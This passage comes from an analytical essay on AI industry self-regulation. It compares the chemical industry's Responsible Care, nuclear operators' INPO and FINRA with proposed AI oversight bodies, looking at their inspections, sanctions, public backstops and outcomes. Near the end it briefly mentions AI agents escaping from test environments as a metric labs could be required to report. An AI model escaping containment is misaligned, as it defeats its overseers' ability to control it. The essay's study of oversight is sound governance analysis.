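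The critics also have commercial interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the labs' warnings "irresponsible", according to CNA, and Nvidia sells more chips when labs train more models. Gomez competes with the labs he accuses. Their arguments, like Amodei's, can still be right despite those interests.

Motives also don't determine a coalition's effects. An ordinary cartel harms customers by producing less, but a pacing agreement is meant to slow progress, so even a purely selfish one could give researchers the extra year they need to make models safe. A sincere agreement could reduce safety if it excluded an open-model developer with a better safeguard, or delayed the labs' defensive tools while attackers kept working.

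Officials can decide whether to grant a waiver without deciding whether they believe Amodei. Mondaq advises labs to define any joint project narrowly, share little commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and consider whom the project might exclude. The government could require all of this for a waiver, and add an expiry date and a government observer. A lab that wanted only to talk about safety would lose little by accepting these conditions.

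## Which voluntary bodies in other industries earned lasting confidence

AI coalitions are too young for anyone to know whether they can keep the confidence of the public or governments for decades. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies set up self-regulatory schemes between 1939 and 1989, so their records are long enough to examine.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

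In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most Americans did not distinguish between them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite trade association figures in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

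The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by making a small reduction, such as using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and the programme did not require outside checks. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of the study.

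King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories had been reporting their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these owned about a third of the facilities. To combine 246 different chemicals into one measure, the researchers calculated each facility's yearly emissions as

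E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆,

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the facility released and w is the chemical's toxicity weight. They set w at 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The researchers then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business.

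The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care does not seem to be the reason. Its members started out dirtier than similar companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. A second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no significant difference in improvement, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

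The programme may have helped in ways that this comparison misses. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it. In two studies published in 2013, with data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds, although members' plants raised their toxic pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. This may be because a company that prevents an explosion saves its own plant, while its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, labs may cooperate better on preventing the theft of model weights than on preventing harm to outsiders.

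The industry later added outside checks. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002), it said it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It then required independent certification of members' management systems. According to a federal report King cites in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

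The emissions data in these studies end in 1996 and 2001, too early to show whether certification helped. Potoski and Prakash's results for ISO 14001, which also relies on outside auditors, suggest it could have helped. But certifiers examine procedures, and a plant can follow its procedures and still pollute heavily.

In the same 2002 reply, the industry pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading environmental initiative. The programme had therefore won official confidence when the best data showed that its members did no better than non-members on emissions. King and Lenox's explanation is that the companies joined forces to protect a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public perceptions without reducing pollution.

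### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from a record 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. That December, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

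Nuclear plant operators had money at stake as well as a reputation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who prefers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to the government's regulator, calls this a "suicide pact". He adds that membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

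About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches people work and reviews documents. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, it shows the chief executives how all their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the other executives, whose money and reputation that plant puts at risk. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

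Embarrassment did not always make managers improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant down because control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and two top executives soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its own assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. They also quote Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

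Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the fullest account of INPO's early years, draws on more than 100 interviews and concludes that self-regulation was a surprising success after an appalling start. The industry's figures are consistent with this. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since 2000, largely because they spend less time offline.

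It is harder to establish how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, which probably made it more effective, but this means researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

INPO and the NRC have both missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, although both bodies had been inspecting the plant. Critics have also accused the NRC of failing to follow up. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, lists 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants, some many years after the NRC had declared the issues resolved.

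INPO also keeps its ratings from the public. When a consumer group sued for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, partly because operators might otherwise stop sharing information. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid, but it leaves the public with little direct reason to trust INPO.

INPO has had more lasting success with the government. Since 1985, under presidents of both parties, the NRC has relied on INPO's accreditation of plants' training programmes instead of writing detailed training rules itself. The NRC can observe INPO's work and could take the job back, so its continued reliance is fairly good evidence of earned confidence. Public support for nuclear energy has been much less stable. In Gallup's polls, it fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016, then recovered to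 61 per cent in 2025. Energy prices and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan probably had more to do with this than INPO, which most people have never heard of.

### FINRA and the public regulator behind it

Investors lost heavily in the crash of 1929, and Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The act let stock exchanges continue to govern themselves under the supervision of a new public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Their self-regulatory organisation merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

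William Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, according to the Cato Institute, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the industry's rules and discipline and to make its own rules. The SEC can now add to or remove FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

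FINRA has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from inside it (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). An outside majority is a sensible safeguard, but the outsiders' interests can change over time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this "composition drift" can turn a board away from public priorities.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms. Because expulsion can end a broker's business, a federal appeals court held in a 2024 ruling on Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection. Cato argues that the supervision needed to make such a body constitutional would also slow it down, and speed is one of the main reasons for having it.

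These powers did not prevent some enormous failures. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board examined how its inspectors had missed the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. It found that several people had warned FINRA's predecessor about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. The SEC had also received repeated warnings about Madoff, so the public supervisor failed too.

Misconduct by individual brokers has been a more persistent problem. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as others to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. In 2020 FINRA proposed tighter rules on high-risk brokers. The campaign group Better Markets dismissed the proposal as harmful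 "incrementalism" in *Proposed FINRA Rule Insufficient, Fails to Protect Investors* (2020).

Outsiders know these numbers partly thanks to FINRA. The three economists used its public database of brokers' disciplinary records, which customers can also use to look up an adviser. INPO offers the public nothing comparable. A body that publishes its members' failures may look worse than one that keeps them secret, even if it does its job better.

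FINRA has lasted, but it has not won general confidence. At a House hearing in March 2026, lawmakers discussed a bill that would move its powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes an executive who says the firms and advisers he hears from would rather answer to the SEC directly. One practical argument for keeping FINRA is that it conducts thousands of examinations a year, mostly with industry money, while the SEC recently lost hundreds of employees.

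Drawing on this history, former Treasury official Steele (2026) accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as the industry's own standards. They also cite Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's support, and expects an AI version without such support to be weaker.

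### The three bodies compared

| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None at first; independent certification later | INPO staff and people from other operators visit every plant | FINRA's own examiners inspect firms |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
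| Public backstop | Environmental regulators, with no formal part in the programme | The NRC, which can shut a plant | The SEC, which can change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties |
| Shared fate among members | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and shared accident costs | Weaker, since customers can move to another broker |
| Measured outcome | No faster fall in emissions than at other companies, but fewer accidents | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with no non-members for comparison | Frequent repeat misconduct, with no comparable market that lacks such a body |

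King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, preferably imposed by "informed outsiders." INPO's history supports this conclusion, since Peach Bottom improved only after the NRC acted. The drop in accidents under Responsible Care is evidence against it. Companies seem to need less policing where they suffer the consequences of failure themselves.

### How far AI resembles them

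A handful of labs build most frontier models, and one lab's disaster could discredit them all, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear operators. David Victor, an academic who sits on the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), therefore recommends starting an AI version of INPO with a few big companies working in the United States. He argues in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning about risks and left punishment to the government. It also had the best experts, since the industry supplied them.

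But most of INPO's founders were regulated utilities with captive customers, so an engineer could show a visitor from another company how a plant worked without losing business. AI labs compete with one another, and a lab that admitted a rival's engineers could give away its most valuable secrets. Victor expects labs to be unwilling to lend key staff and suggests hiring engineers who care about safety instead. Thomas estimates that each would be paid about $1 million a year. Fifty of them would cost $50 million a year, which the largest labs could easily afford together.

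Labs also lack the nuclear industry's financial tie, because no law makes one lab pay for another's accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a compulsory shared insurer, which would create such a tie. Victor thinks the American government may no longer be able to credibly threaten intervention, and without that threat a lab has less reason to accept unwelcome findings.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and frontier AI may be measurement. Reactor operators can count emergency shutdowns, but there is no settled science of testing frontier AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Models become too capable for the existing tests, and a certificate can become outdated when a company changes the model.

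Counting disasters would take too long to show whether a new body works. Suppose each of six labs has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident every year. If the body halved that risk, the expected number of incidents over ten years would fall from 3 to 1.5. But there would be a 19 per cent chance of seeing no more than one incident even if the body had achieved nothing, and a 44 per cent chance of seeing two or more even if it had worked. King and Lenox had data on thousands of facilities that released chemicals every year, so they could detect much smaller differences.

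Like early Responsible Care, the accord lets companies write their own internal standards, but it improves on that programme by requiring an external auditor from the start. However, the chemical industry's critics also had emissions figures that companies reported under a separate law, whether or not they belonged to the programme. If all AI labs had to report, for example, how often their agents escaped from test environments, using the same definition, researchers could similarly compare members with non-members.

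Even if Congress gave SAFA the legal powers its plans lack, expelling a lab would be harder than expelling one of the more than 3,200 firms FINRA oversees. A broker's customers can move their accounts, but a government or hospital that has built its systems around one lab's models might plead against expelling it. Thomas would start with lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and suspensions to a public supervisor.

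An AI body would also handle more dangerous information than FINRA does. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, while a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. Because it could not publish everything it found, it would have more trouble than FINRA showing the public that it was doing its job.

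Proposals differ on how to keep the industry's money from influencing the results. The Council on Foreign Relations article would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that no lab paid its inspectors directly. Cato would have several specialised bodies instead of a single powerful one, each under an agency that already knows the field, such as a health agency for biological risks. INPO takes its members' money and still gives them bad ratings, which suggests that industry funding alone does not compromise a body. But INPO's members would all suffer the consequences of an accident, so they have reason to want harsh inspectors.

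Three selected cases cannot establish which of these features matter most. INPO differed from early Responsible Care in almost every row of the table, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of insurance, shared liability and the NRC. The cases are also famous partly because the organisations survived, and historians have written less about voluntary bodies that collapsed after a few years. A different selection could have included the credit-rating firms, which held official confidence for more than 30 years before losing it in the financial crisis of 2008.
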